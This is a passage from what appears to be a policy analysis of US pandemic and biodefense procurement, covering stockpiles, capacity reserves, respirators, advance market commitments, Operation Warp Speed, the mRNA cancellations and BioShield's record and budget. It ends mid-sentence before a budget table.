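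States are also tempted to save money on stockpiles. In 2006 California bought three mobile hospitals, about 2,400 ventilators and 50 million respirators for use in disasters. In 2011, with its budget in deficit, it stopped paying for their upkeep, which cost about $5.8 million a year. A recession strains many state budgets at the same time, so several stockpiles could run down together.

### Paying firms to reserve capacity

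Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, in their Harvard report on biosecurity, propose reserving part of existing industry's capacity. Under their *National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve*, companies would agree in advance to give the government a share of their capacity in an emergency, perhaps 10 per cent. The reserve would cover laboratories that identify pathogens and design countermeasures, computing power, facilities and staff for clinical trials, and factories that make vaccines and drugs. The companies would use them to serve ordinary customers the rest of the time.

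The model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which the United States created in 1951. Airlines promise aircraft and crews to the Defense Department for a crisis. In return, the department guarantees them minimum contracts and gives them priority for its ordinary business, even if it never calls on them. The contracts were worth between $736.5 million and $2.1 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. The department has activated the fleet three times, for the Gulf War, the Iraq War and the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021.

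Companies in the biological reserve would likewise receive guaranteed government contracts or standby payments, along with faster contracting and access to government materials and data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want protection from lawsuits, an antitrust exemption that lets competitors plan together, annual audits and regular exercises.

This plan deals with the main weakness of the Baltimore plant. A factory that makes commercial drugs all year has trained staff, a recent inspection record and customers who complain about poor quality. The plan also spreads the work among many companies, so contamination in one building would matter less.

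But a factory is much harder to redirect than an aeroplane. An airliner can carry soldiers the day after carrying tourists, and the air fleet's deadlines are 24 to 48 hours. Staff at a vaccine factory have to clean the equipment, learn a new process, make test batches and satisfy the FDA. Contracts signed in advance could save weeks of negotiation but would still leave most of these steps. Emergent's contract had also reserved capacity and required readiness, and the company still failed to deliver. An audit of documents might miss the same problem again, so the government would probably need to pay each factory to make a real product at full scale every year or two.

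The reserve would also be hard to fund. The Defense Department has to move troops and cargo every year, so it can reward airlines with business it needs anyway. Health agencies buy much less routine factory work, so more of their payments would be purely for standby, which Congress tends to cut. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recognise that the plan needs a new law and dedicated funding, possibly money that does not expire at the end of the year.

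Companies may also be reluctant to honour the agreement when other customers offer more, as Philips was when it could sell its commercial ventilators for a higher price. Diverting a tenth of a factory in a pandemic could cause shortages of the cancer drug or childhood vaccine it normally makes. The contract would need penalties large enough to deter companies from breaking it. It would also need to bind any company that buys the firm, because a takeover could otherwise end the arrangement, as one ended Newport's.

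For common medicines, ASPR is using a simpler approach that relies on everyday demand from hospitals and pharmacies, which should help keep the factories running. It is working with 14 companies to make more than 30 critical medicines in the United States and has begun to store their active ingredients, according to its *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026). The approach would be less useful for a vaccine against a new virus.

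### Respirators and clean air against an unknown pathogen

Respirators can protect people from the first day of an outbreak of an airborne disease, whereas factories cannot start making a vaccine until scientists have designed one. Respirator fibres trap particles through collisions and static charge, whatever virus the particles contain. An attacker might alter a virus to escape an antibody, but a filter could still catch the particles carrying it. Respirators do little against diseases that spread through food, insects or touch.

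An N95 respirator stops 95 per cent of particles in a laboratory, but that does not mean it prevents 95 per cent of infections. Radonovich and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2019) compared N95s with surgical masks among 2,862 American health workers. Workers caught influenza in 8.2 per cent of the seasons in which they used respirators and 7.2 per cent of those in which they used surgical masks, a difference that could be due to chance. Loeb and colleagues (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2022) found COVID-19 in 9.3 per cent of health workers assigned to N95s and 10.5 per cent of those assigned to surgical masks, but their trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

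Neither trial included a group without masks, so they cannot show how much a respirator protects compared with no mask. Participants also wore their masks or respirators only for certain work, and could catch the same diseases at home or in a shop. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who would wear a well-fitting respirator throughout a far deadlier epidemic, though they are good evidence that handing out respirators is not enough if people wear them only some of the time.

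Air cleaning does not depend on people's behaviour in the same way. Ventilation replaces contaminated air, filters remove particles, and ultraviolet lamps can inactivate airborne microbes. In a hospital in Lima, Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. They reported in *PLoS Medicine* in 2009 that 35 per cent of the animals that breathed untreated air became infected, compared with 9.5 per cent when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. The experiment shows that cleaning the air can prevent infection at a distance, but not how much it would help two people talking face to face. There are also fewer trials in ordinary buildings.

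Reusable respirators could make a large reserve much cheaper. Each has a rubber-like facepiece with replaceable filters and costs roughly $30 to $40. Buying one for each of 10 million essential workers at $40 would cost $400 million, or $40 million a year if they lasted ten years, plus new filters. If the same workers used one disposable respirator a day for six months, they would need 1.8 billion. Some American hospitals were turning to reusable models in 2014 as their supplies from the H1N1 pandemic expired, according to Relias Media's *As H1N1 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals turn to reusables*. Staff have to clean reusable respirators between uses, and many models make speech harder to understand.

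The United States rebuilt its supply of disposable respirators after the shortage. By October 2020 the stockpile had eight times as many N95s as before the pandemic, according to HHS's *Building a More Resilient Strategic National Stockpile*. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Dawn O'Connell, then the HHS official in charge of preparedness, later told the Senate that it had 35 times as many. If the stockpile started with 12 million, that would be about 420 million, more than Azar's minimum but only an eighth of the higher estimate of need.

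That count dates from 2021, so respirators already in the stockpile then are now at least about five years old. Unless ASPR has replaced them, many have passed their expiry dates. The agency's recent warehouse closures and reliance on state stockpiles resemble the policy that left the federal stockpile with 12 million respirators in 2020, except that HHS now openly asks the states to make up the shortfall.

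Equipment that cleans indoor air has to be installed in schools, offices and hospitals before an outbreak starts, so a government cannot rely on a stockpile of it. Building owners would pay for most of the equipment, and they have no reason to count the benefit to the rest of the country. They have some reason to maintain it, since cleaner air may also reduce colds, influenza and exposure to smoke. A government that subsidised installation could therefore leave more of the upkeep to the people who benefit each year.

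## Operation Warp Speed and advance purchase commitments

Although the Baltimore factory wasted most of the vaccine it made, the United States authorized two COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery. Through Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between HHS and the Defense Department, the government had ordered vaccines from six companies before anyone knew whether they would work, and it agreed to pay five of them before approval. Since the early 2000s, economists had been promoting a different arrangement, the advance market commitment, in which the buyer promises a price and leaves the research to the companies. People often use that name for BARDA's contracts too, although they work differently.

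### Why a company wants the price in advance

In an *advance market commitment*, a government or charity promises to pay a set price per dose to any supplier whose product meets a published standard. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, trace the idea to a 2004 proposal for vaccines against diseases such as malaria. Donors would add to what poor countries paid for a new vaccine, and in return the manufacturer would keep its own price close to production cost.

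The promise addresses the *hold-up problem*. A company has to pay for research and a factory before it can negotiate a sale. It cannot get that money back, so it will accept any price above the cost of making another dose. A government that is the only large customer can therefore force the price down. Companies foresee this, so they may not start the research, or may build too small a factory.

Suppose research on a vaccine costs $200 million and has an even chance of success. A government wants 100 million doses, which cost $2 each to make and are worth $15 each to the public. Without an advance purchase commitment, the company expects the government to bargain the price down to $3.

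| | No promise | $7 a dose promised |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on 100 million doses if the research succeeds | $100 million | $500 million |
| Expected profit, at a 50 per cent chance of success | $50 million | $250 million |
| Expected profit after paying for research | −$150 million | +$50 million |

With the promise, the public can expect a net benefit of $400 million, which is half of $8 a dose on 100 million doses. The company won't take part otherwise, and the government gets nothing. But once the vaccine exists, the government could save $400 million by offering $3 a dose after all, so the promise works only if the company believes it is binding.

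Economists call a reward for success *pull* funding and direct payment for research *push* funding. Companies usually know more than officials about which project will succeed, and with pull funding officials do not have to guess. Kremer and colleagues see pull funding as an addition to push funding, not a replacement.

A promised price does not by itself ensure that a supplier will build a large enough factory. If a single supplier can collect a fixed subsidy on each dose until the fund runs out, it will eventually receive the whole fund even if its factory is small. A bigger factory would only let it collect the money sooner. Kremer and colleagues therefore recommend tying each company's share of the fund to the yearly output it promises.

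### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The first real test of an advance purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization estimated in 2007 that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Rich countries already had a vaccine, and versions that covered the strains common in poorer countries were in late trials. That year five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the commitment.

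The scheme opened in 2009 under Gavi, which buys vaccines for low-income countries. Companies could compete for ten-year contracts to supply 73 countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. Planners expected these countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply a share of that amount received the same share of the fund, as an extra payment on its early sales. GSK and Pfizer each first promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the total, which entitled each to $225 million.

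By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were using the vaccine. Two years later it reached nearly half of the children in the target group, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and two colleagues, who all helped design the scheme, estimate that more than 150 million children were immunized and 700,000 lives saved. They acknowledge that these are results of the vaccine, and that nobody knows when it would have arrived without the commitment.

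One estimate of the commitment's own effect comes from comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought in the same period without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. A comparison of only two vaccines is weak evidence, though. WHO did not recommend rotavirus vaccine for all countries until 2009, after trials in Africa and Asia, and that alone would have slowed its introduction.

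The main criticism was about price. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, campaigned for GSK and Pfizer to charge $5 per child, less than half the $10.50 that three doses cost at the start. Kremer and colleagues reply that a donor should offer more than the expected cost of production, because losing a supplier would lead to far more deaths than a lower price would prevent. They calculate that offering $3.50 a dose was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 per cent risk that the companies would refuse. The 4 per cent figure depends heavily on what else the donors could have done with the savings. Kremer and colleagues also concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both kept supplying when the price fell to $2.90. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019, reportedly at $2.

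The vaccine was nearly finished when the donors made their commitment, so the experience is evidence that a commitment can expand production, but not that it can persuade a company to begin research on a vaccine that doesn't exist. Kremer and colleagues think commitments for products further from completion could do more good, but they also see why politicians avoid them. Companies with a nearly finished product lobby harder, and a minister who backs an early-stage one will probably have left office before it succeeds.

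### How BARDA's contracts differ

BARDA's purchases resemble an advance market commitment in that the government promises to buy something before it is ready. Even the economists who study these commitments use the term loosely. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, a later paper by Kremer, Levin and Snyder, describes the funding of COVID-19 vaccines as "variations on AMCs". The differences affect who takes the risk:

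| | Advance market commitment | BioShield contract | Warp Speed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Any company that meets the standard | One named company | Named companies, six in all |
| Price | Published in advance, on the same terms for all | Negotiated | Negotiated separately with each company |
| Timing of payment | When countries buy doses | Mainly on delivery, with up to half beforehand | At milestones before authorization, except for Pfizer |
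| Cost of failed research | Falls on the company | Falls on the company, unless BARDA shares it | Falls largely on the government, except for Pfizer |

VaxGen's anthrax contract was thus an advance purchase contract. No other company could have earned the $877.5 million by producing a better vaccine first.

An open commitment would be hard to use against many biological threats. Countries supported by Gavi bought the pneumococcal vaccine because their children were dying of the disease, but hardly anyone would buy a smallpox vaccine before an attack. The government would therefore have to buy the vaccine for its stockpile and decide how much to buy. It would also need to publish a standard for the product, which it cannot do for a pathogen nobody has seen. And companies would have to trust Congress to keep its promise for a decade or more, even though Congress took back or transferred about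 two-fifths of BioShield's original fund.

Advance purchase commitments fit better where several companies could make a known product. A standing offer for any anthrax vaccine that met a standard might have reduced the government's dependence on Emergent, but it would also have divided a small market. Kremer and colleagues warn that reserving money for later suppliers weakens the incentive to be first.

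### Six vaccines on three technologies

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. HHS signed its first development agreements, with Johnson & Johnson, Moderna and Sanofi, in March and April, before Warp Speed began in May. The programme assembled a portfolio of six vaccines that used three technologies. mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body uses to make a piece of the virus. Viral vector vaccines deliver such instructions inside a harmless virus. Protein vaccines contain the piece itself, made in a factory.

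GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) gives the terms of each company's first large order. All six were for 100 million doses:

| Company | Technology | First order | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorized December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | Authorized December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.0 billion | Authorized February 2021, restricted in 2022 |
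| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | Never authorized |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Authorized July 2022 |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | Never authorized |

Pfizer took the most risk. It accepted no federal money for development and agreed to be paid $19.50 a dose on delivery, and only after the FDA had authorized the vaccine. The other five could earn milestone payments before the FDA made a decision. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, received $430 million in April for trials and other development work. Its production contract then set a price of $12.25 a dose, plus a bonus for speed of $3 a dose, worth up to $300 million in total, if the FDA authorized the vaccine by 31 January 2021.

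In return for early payment, the five companies let officials into their factories to watch for problems. They also agreed to license their technology to another manufacturer if they chose to stop making the vaccine or went bankrupt. The licensing clause did not cover a company that kept trying to make the vaccine but failed, as happened at the Baltimore plant.

Warp Speed saved time mainly by overlapping steps that companies normally complete one after another. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), clinical trial phases overlapped, and companies started large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished. Companies usually wait because, if a trial fails, any doses already made have to be thrown away. The government accepted that risk because each month of delay meant more deaths.

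| Date | Days since the sequence | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2020 | 65 | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 15 May 2020 | 125 | The White House announces Warp Speed |
| 27 July 2020 | 198 | Moderna and Pfizer begin their final trials |
| 9 November 2020 | 303 | Pfizer reports that its vaccine works |
| 11 December 2020 | 335 | The FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine |
| 18 December 2020 | 342 | The FDA authorizes Moderna's vaccine |
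| 27 February 2021 | 413 | The FDA authorizes Johnson & Johnson's vaccine |
| 25 May 2021 | 500 | Half of American adults are fully vaccinated |

Half the portfolio missed the main vaccination campaign. Sanofi's first formulation produced too weak a response in older people, and the company had to start its mid-stage trial again. Novavax had manufacturing trouble. The FDA paused AstraZeneca's American trial for more than six weeks after a volunteer fell ill, and the company never applied for authorization. In April 2021 officials also paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine to investigate rare blood clots.

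Both protein vaccines were late, although they used the most established of the three technologies. If the government had cautiously backed only that technology, it would have had no vaccine to offer Americans until the summer of 2022. Spreading its orders let the government withstand these failures, as it could not with VaxGen. It was also expensive. GAO found that the government had committed at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021, about 24 times BioShield's budget for 2026.

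### How much the contracts contributed

Pfizer's vaccine was first, and it owed the least to Warp Speed. The company signed its American contract in July 2020, the month its final trial began, and its German partner BioNTech had support from its own government. Pfizer could afford to pay for development because it expected every rich country to want the vaccine. It sold $36.8 billion worth in 2021. A company working on a smallpox drug cannot expect similar sales, so it would be unlikely to turn down federal development money.

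The case for the contracts is stronger with Moderna. Officials told GAO that the milestone payments helped the company's cash flow, and it would have struggled to pay for a 30,000-person trial and equip factories at the same time. Without federal support, its vaccine would probably have arrived later or in much smaller quantities.

All of the companies started from earlier research, much of it public. Before the pandemic, government and university scientists studying a related coronavirus had found how to hold its spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Moderna, Pfizer, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax all used that design. In 2013, the Defense Department's research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its mRNA technology. This research all predated Warp Speed, and comparable work may not exist for an unfamiliar virus.

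The trials also finished quickly because the virus was widespread. Pfizer's final analysis needed only 170 cases of COVID-19 among about 44,000 volunteers, and these accumulated quickly during an autumn wave. If public health measures had kept the virus rare, fewer people would have fallen ill, but the trials would have taken longer.

Military officials brought experience with large contracts and supply chains. All six vaccines had priority for materials under the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government have its orders filled ahead of other orders. Pfizer shipped its own vaccine, and a central distributor shipped the others.

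The vaccine rollout went badly at first. Officials had spoken of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then. State officials often did not know how many doses they would receive or when. Vaccination then sped up, and by 27 March 2021 health workers had given almost 148 million doses.

Warp Speed therefore sped up the supply of doses more than it sped up the discovery of a vaccine. That was still a large achievement, since a vaccine protects nobody until there are enough doses. The contracts also determined who received the early doses, and Americans got some of theirs sooner because countries that had ordered later waited longer.

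### The value of making more doses sooner

In *Science* in 2021, Castillo and colleagues estimated that a worldwide capacity of 3 billion vaccine courses a year would produce benefits of $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 for each course of yearly capacity. Capacity for another billion courses would add less because it would only shorten the wait, but by their estimate it would still be worth between $576 and $989 a course, compared with the $6 to $40 governments were paying.

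These estimates include the wider economic damage of the pandemic and assume that people would take the vaccine. Even if they are several times too high, the benefit of an extra factory would far exceed its cost. A manufacturer would receive only the price of the doses, so it had little reason to build the extra factory itself. A higher price per dose would not fully solve this because, as Kremer and colleagues explain, a company can collect the same money more slowly from a smaller plant.

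Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Preparing for a Pandemic* that a buyer who wants speed should pay for manufacturing capacity directly and carry most of the risk of failure, while keeping some reward for early delivery. Their advice for an emergency looks much more like Moderna's contract than the pneumococcal scheme, although two of the co-authors, Kremer and Snyder, are leading advocates of advance market commitments.

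Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) propose building enough capacity before the next pandemic to vaccinate 70 per cent of humanity within six months, by spending $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, worldwide. They expect a net gain of more than $400 billion. They assume that the factories would work when needed, but the Baltimore plant is a reason to budget for some failures.

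### HHS cancels its mRNA vaccine projects

An mRNA manufacturer can switch to a new virus by changing the genetic instructions and keeping most of the process. For this reason, BARDA funded a range of mRNA projects after 2020. In May 2025 HHS revoked Moderna's contract to develop a bird flu vaccine, worth nearly $600 million, as The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* reports. On 5 August HHS announced that it was ending 22 more mRNA projects, worth nearly $500 million in total, and that BARDA would start no new ones.

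Some of the 22 were proposals that HHS had not yet funded, including ones from Pfizer and Sanofi. HHS ended contracts with Emory University and the company Tiba Biotech, and removed the mRNA work from several other contracts. It let a few projects in their final stages finish.

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He said the money would go to safer and broader methods that keep working as viruses mutate, and the department gave whole-virus vaccines as an example.

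mRNA vaccines greatly reduce severe illness and death, which matter most in a pandemic, though Kennedy is right that they do not stop every infection and that protection against infection weakens as the virus changes. Full Fact's *Robert F Kennedy Jr wrong about mRNA vaccines’ effectiveness* (2025) rejects his claim about their effectiveness against COVID-19 and notes that an mRNA flu vaccine had recently outperformed standard ones in a trial. It also says it is misleading to claim that mRNA vaccines encourage new mutations, since immunity from any vaccine or from infection can favour new variants. CIDRAP's *Comprehensive review affirms that COVID mRNA vaccines are safe, effective* reports that a review found that the vaccines have substantial benefits and that serious side effects are rare.

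Kennedy's standard would also rule out the alternatives. Conventional flu vaccines are usually less than 50 per cent effective at preventing infection, and they take months to make. A method that allows quick updates is an advantage if the worry is mutation.

*RFK Jr. Cancels $500M in mRNA Vaccine Research Projects* (Edwards, 2025) reports that many health officials predicted the decision would slow the response to the next pandemic. How much the response slows depends on how much private companies do without BARDA. In the summer of 2026, the FDA approved the first mRNA flu vaccine, Moderna's mFlusiva, for people aged 50 and over. The agency had at first refused to review the application, but reversed that decision a week later after infectious disease experts protested (CIDRAP, *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval*). For the oldest group, the approval is provisional until Moderna supplies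 more evidence.

In *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine*, Live Science asked specialists whether the approval meant the government had changed its mind about the technology. Jeff Coller, who studies RNA at Johns Hopkins University, did not think it did. HHS has not reversed the cancellations.

In late 2026 the technology is in commercial use but has no new support from BARDA, the main American agency for pandemic vaccines. A flu vaccine that people take every year should help keep Moderna's factories running and its staff in practice. BARDA's money was meant for vaccines that have no ordinary market, and flu vaccine sales do not pay for those, though other funders may support some of them.

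The cancellations also affect companies that never worked on mRNA. The government withdrew for reasons that had little to do with the companies' performance, whereas in the hold-up problem a buyer returns to bargain over the price. A company considering a ten-year BARDA project now has to allow for such a withdrawal, either by asking for more money early or by staying away.

### A prize for antivirals

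BARDA has been trying another form of pull funding, the SMART Antiviral Prize, which rewards teams for progress towards drugs that work against several viruses in the same family. In August 2026 ASPR raised the total from $100 million to $150 million and named nine first-stage winners, who receive $2.5 million each (ASPR, 2026). They include universities, a cancer centre and the Japanese drug company Shionogi. They are targeting two viral families that include dengue, Zika, West Nile and chikungunya, for which the FDA has approved no broad-spectrum antiviral.

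The next stage offers up to $52.5 million to teams that find promising compounds and gather early evidence about them. Because the competition has several stages, a small laboratory can take part without first raising the whole cost of development, and BARDA loses less if an idea fails.

Unlike an advance market commitment, a prize pays for a technical result, regardless of how many doses anyone buys later. The winners will finish the competition with a candidate drug but no guaranteed customer. Kadlec puts the cost of a new drug at more than $1 billion, several times the whole prize fund. Dengue is common enough to give a company some hope of ordinary sales, but a drug for a rarer virus family would still need a buyer such as BioShield.

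### The goal of a vaccine in 100 days

In 2021, G7 leaders endorsed the *100 Days Mission*, a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for use within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. IPPS, which tracks the mission, counts from WHO's declaration of an emergency. Britain authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine, Pfizer's, on 2 December 2020, 307 days after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, more than 200 days have passed without an authorized vaccine.

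Faster laboratory work alone cannot meet the target. Pfizer's final trial took 105 days from its start to its first results, longer than the entire target, even with the virus spreading fast. Scientists would have to do most of the work before the outbreak, and CEPI wants them to run human trials of prototype vaccines against the most dangerous viral families. Once a manufacturer had adapted a prototype to the new virus, regulators could allow limited use based on the earlier safety data and the immune response, while a full trial continued.

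Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call this kind of readiness a "warm start" in their Harvard report. A warm start means giving people a vaccine backed by less evidence than the COVID-19 vaccines had, which is easier to justify for a disease that kills a third of its patients than for one that kills one in 200.

In a 2024 paper in *The Lancet Global Health*, Barnsley and colleagues estimated that a vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths from COVID-19, most of them in poorer countries. They put the figure at about 11 million if governments had also invested in factories and health systems.

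The United States is spending far less than its own agencies say preparedness requires. According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, the agencies estimate that BARDA needs $33.2 billion for all threats from 2027 to 2029, compared with $5.3 billion if funding stays flat. For 2027 alone, they estimated that BARDA needs $13.7 billion, but the president requested about $1.5 billion for its development work and BioShield together. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the agencies' budget lacks a cohesive plan, which will make it hard to set priorities if Congress provides only part of the money.

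## What the procurement record shows as a whole

By July 2024, twenty years after Congress created Project BioShield, the government had used over $12 billion of the programme's money to support 39 products, according to ASPR. More than half of that money must date from after 2013, because the original ten-year fund held only $5.6 billion.

### What the official counts include

The FDA had already approved three of the 39, all for radiation and nuclear emergencies, when HHS bought them in 2004 and 2005. It has since approved 22 of the other 36. Two more are available under a different form of regulation, and six were in late development in 2024. ASPR does not account for the remaining six, which presumably include failures such as VaxGen's anthrax vaccine.

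ASPR's undated web page on the programme lists 29 projects, 25 approved products and 23 products added to the stockpile. The two sources match on approvals, since three plus 22 is 25. The gap between 39 and 29 is harder to explain because ASPR doesn't define "product" or "project". One project may cover several products, such as the capsule and intravenous forms of tecovirimat, or the lower count may leave out abandoned work. The Alliance for Biosecurity, a coalition of companies that lobbies for countermeasure funding, gives a third figure of 30 products.

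The apparent success rate depends on whether products or projects are counted. The 25 approvals are 64 per cent of the 39 products but 86 per cent of the 29 projects. Both rates are far above the one in six that Kadlec gives for drugs entering clinical trials, but BioShield mostly buys products already well advanced in development.

Approvals are also a weak measure of protection. The FDA approves a product for a stated use, whether or not the stockpile holds enough usable doses or can deliver them in time. When mpox arrived in 2022, Jynneos was already approved, but the stockpile held hardly any usable doses. Some approvals, including tecovirimat's, rest on animal studies that no outbreak has confirmed.

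Several approvals can cover the same threat while another threat has none. In BioShield's first ten years, HHS committed about nine-tenths of the program's money to countermeasures for anthrax, smallpox and botulism, according to figures from the Congressional Research Service. The FDA has still approved no vaccine or treatment for Marburg virus, which is also on the government's list of material threats. BARDA's wider tally of 110 approvals and clearances by March 2026 counts a diagnostic test the same as a vaccine.

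ASPR has a more informative measure for nerve agents. It keeps containers of antidote around the country, and more than 90 per cent of Americans live within an hour of one.

### Ten purchases compared

Ten purchases and commitments made between 2004 and 2020 differ in ways that might explain how they turned out. Nine are American, and the tenth is Gavi's commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine.

| Purchase | Who bore the technical risk | Other buyers | When the money came | What it works against | Upkeep | Result in use |
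|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaxGen's anthrax vaccine | Mostly the company | None | On delivery | One bacterium | Never needed | Never delivered |
| Emergent's older anthrax vaccine | Little risk, already licensed | US military | After licensing | One bacterium | Funded through repeat orders | Untested by an attack |
| Jynneos | Shared | Few | Before approval | Smallpox and its relatives | Doses expired before a longer-lasting version was ready | Worked against mpox, but most doses came late |
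| Tecovirimat | Shared | Few | Before approval | Intended for the smallpox family | Funded so far | No benefit in two mpox trials |
| Ebola vaccines and antibodies | Shared | Few | Before approval | One species of the virus | Due to move to the stockpile's budget | Several worked well against that species |
| N95 respirators | Little risk, existing product | Hospitals and industry | Ordinary purchase | Most airborne diseases | Not replaced after 2009 | Used in 2009, mostly gone by 2020 |
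| Low-cost ventilators | Shared | Hospitals, for dearer models | In stages | Breathing failure from any cause | Never needed | None in the stockpile in March 2020 |
| Baltimore vaccine factory | Mostly the government | Drug companies | Before production | Many diseases | Too little regular work | About three-quarters of doses never used |
| Warp Speed vaccines | Mostly the government, except for Pfizer | Most countries | Before authorization, except for Pfizer | One virus | Supported by commercial sales | Two authorized within a year |
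| Pneumococcal vaccine | The companies | Rich countries | On delivery | One bacterium | Supported by routine childhood vaccination | Over 150 million children immunized |

Neglected upkeep is the most consistent cause of failure. Officials let the stockpiles of Jynneos and N95 respirators run down, and the Baltimore factory failed partly because it had too little regular work. A few cases are enough to support this conclusion, because any product with a short shelf life runs out if nobody replaces it.

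Other buyers usually help get a product developed and made. Demand from rich countries gave companies a reason to finish the pneumococcal and COVID-19 vaccines and to build factories for them. But companies selling in an ordinary market do not reserve supply for the government in a crisis, as the respirator and ventilator purchases showed.

Projects succeeded and failed under both payment on delivery and early payment. Payment on delivery worked with Pfizer and the pneumococcal vaccine but failed with VaxGen, while early payment worked with Moderna but not in Baltimore. VaxGen had no other customer for its vaccine and too little money to survive a setback, whereas Pfizer had plenty of customers and money. That difference probably mattered more than the payment terms.

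Buying broadly useful products did not guarantee success either. Respirators and ventilators work against the widest range of diseases, yet both purchases left the stockpile short in 2020. The government did better when it backed several candidates at once. Warp Speed and the Ebola purchases succeeded even though some of their products failed, whereas the failed VaxGen and Newport purchases each relied on a single company for the new product.

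Ten cases are too few to show how much each of these features matters, since six features with only two possible values each could combine in 64 ways. The cases also aren't all independent, because Emergent was responsible for two of them. Warp Speed differed from the VaxGen contract in almost everything, including the amount of money and the urgency, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the payment terms. Auditors, congressional committees and reporters investigate failures more often than purchases that go smoothly, so the best-documented cases probably make the programme look worse than it is.

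However, a few cases are enough to disprove a general rule. Pfizer's vaccine shows that companies will sometimes develop a countermeasure without early payment, and the Baltimore factory shows that paying for capacity in advance does not guarantee that it will be available.

### Small outbreaks, but no large attack

None of BioShield's products has been used in the kind of large attack the government bought it for. The evidence from real use comes from natural outbreaks and isolated cases. Doctors have used the programme's botulism antitoxin for natural cases and its anthrax antitoxins for skin infections.

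In its July 2026 multiyear budget, ASPR describes several recent uses of the stockpile. In 2024 the CDC identified anthrax toxin in a Louisiana patient within hours, and the stockpile sent an antibody treatment. The patient recovered, but had also received antibiotics and other care, so one case cannot show what the antibody contributed.

During an Ebola outbreak in the DRC in September 2025, CDC staff hand-carried diagnostic tests there from the stockpile. The United States also released doses of Inmazeb, the antibody treatment that BioShield had bought under the name REGN-EB3. The last patient left treatment in October, after 64 cases and 45 deaths.

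Ethiopia confirmed an outbreak of Marburg virus on 14 November 2025. It asked the United States for up to 5,000 doses of an experimental vaccine whose development BARDA was funding, and HHS approved up to 2,500. A vaccine trial began on 8 December, 24 days after the outbreak was confirmed. The equivalent trial for Bundibugyo virus took more than five months to start. Having doses of a candidate vaccine ready therefore saved a great deal of time, but the outbreak ended before the trial could show whether the vaccine worked. The trial vaccinated 527 people and produced only safety and immune-response data.

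These uses are encouraging, but they involved small quantities and a few patients, so they are weak evidence about whether officials could distribute millions of doses within days of an anthrax attack.

### The budget for 2025 to 2029

ASPR and its partner agencies estimate that they need $66.9 billion for countermeasures over the five years. If funding from 2027 onwards stayed at the level the president requested for 2026, they would fall short by half, or $33.5 billion. BARDA, including its BioShield purchases and influenza work, accounts for $27.9 billion of the gap.

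The agencies underestimated their funding. For 2026, Congress gave BARDA's development work, BioShield and the stockpile a combined $675 million more than the president had requested. If Congress did the same each year from 2027 to 2029, the gap would shrink by about $2 billion, to roughly $31.5 billion.

The estimate of need is less reliable than the estimate of income. In estimating need, the agencies ignored competing priorities, and the National Institutes of Health acknowledge that their own share is an overestimate. BARDA's estimated needs rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, then fall to $8.5 billion in 2028. Few organisations could spend nearly eight times as much money well with a year's notice. The Alliance for Biosecurity, whose members would receive much of the money, asked for about $3.1 billion for the same kinds of work in 2026. That request does not establish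 the true need either, because a lobby group asks for what it thinks Congress might grant.

The agencies assign about 65 per cent of the five-year total to emerging diseases and products that work against many threats. This share overstates how much would go towards threats that nobody has named, because it includes $15.7 billion for pandemic influenza and $4.5 billion for drugs against resistant infections, both familiar problems. Work that does not depend on a particular threat accounts for $22.5 billion, about a third of the total. The traditional biological weapons agents, including anthrax, smallpox and Ebola, account for 11 per cent.

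The agencies' plans have shifted towards unknown threats much more than their spending has. In 2025 BARDA's main budget line for developing threat-agnostic products was $87 million of its $2.1 billion total, and the president asked for only $43 million for 2026. BARDA estimates it needs $4.9 billion for this line in 2027. BioShield money cannot fill the gap, because the law restricts it to listed threats.

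The stockpile faces a more immediate problem. By 2029 it is due to take over up to 13 products that BioShield first bought, including two that moved in 2025. They include anthrax vaccine and antitoxin, Jynneos, tecovirimat, three Ebola products and treatments for radiation injuries. ASPR's estimates, in millions of dollars, show how quickly replacing them becomes expensive:

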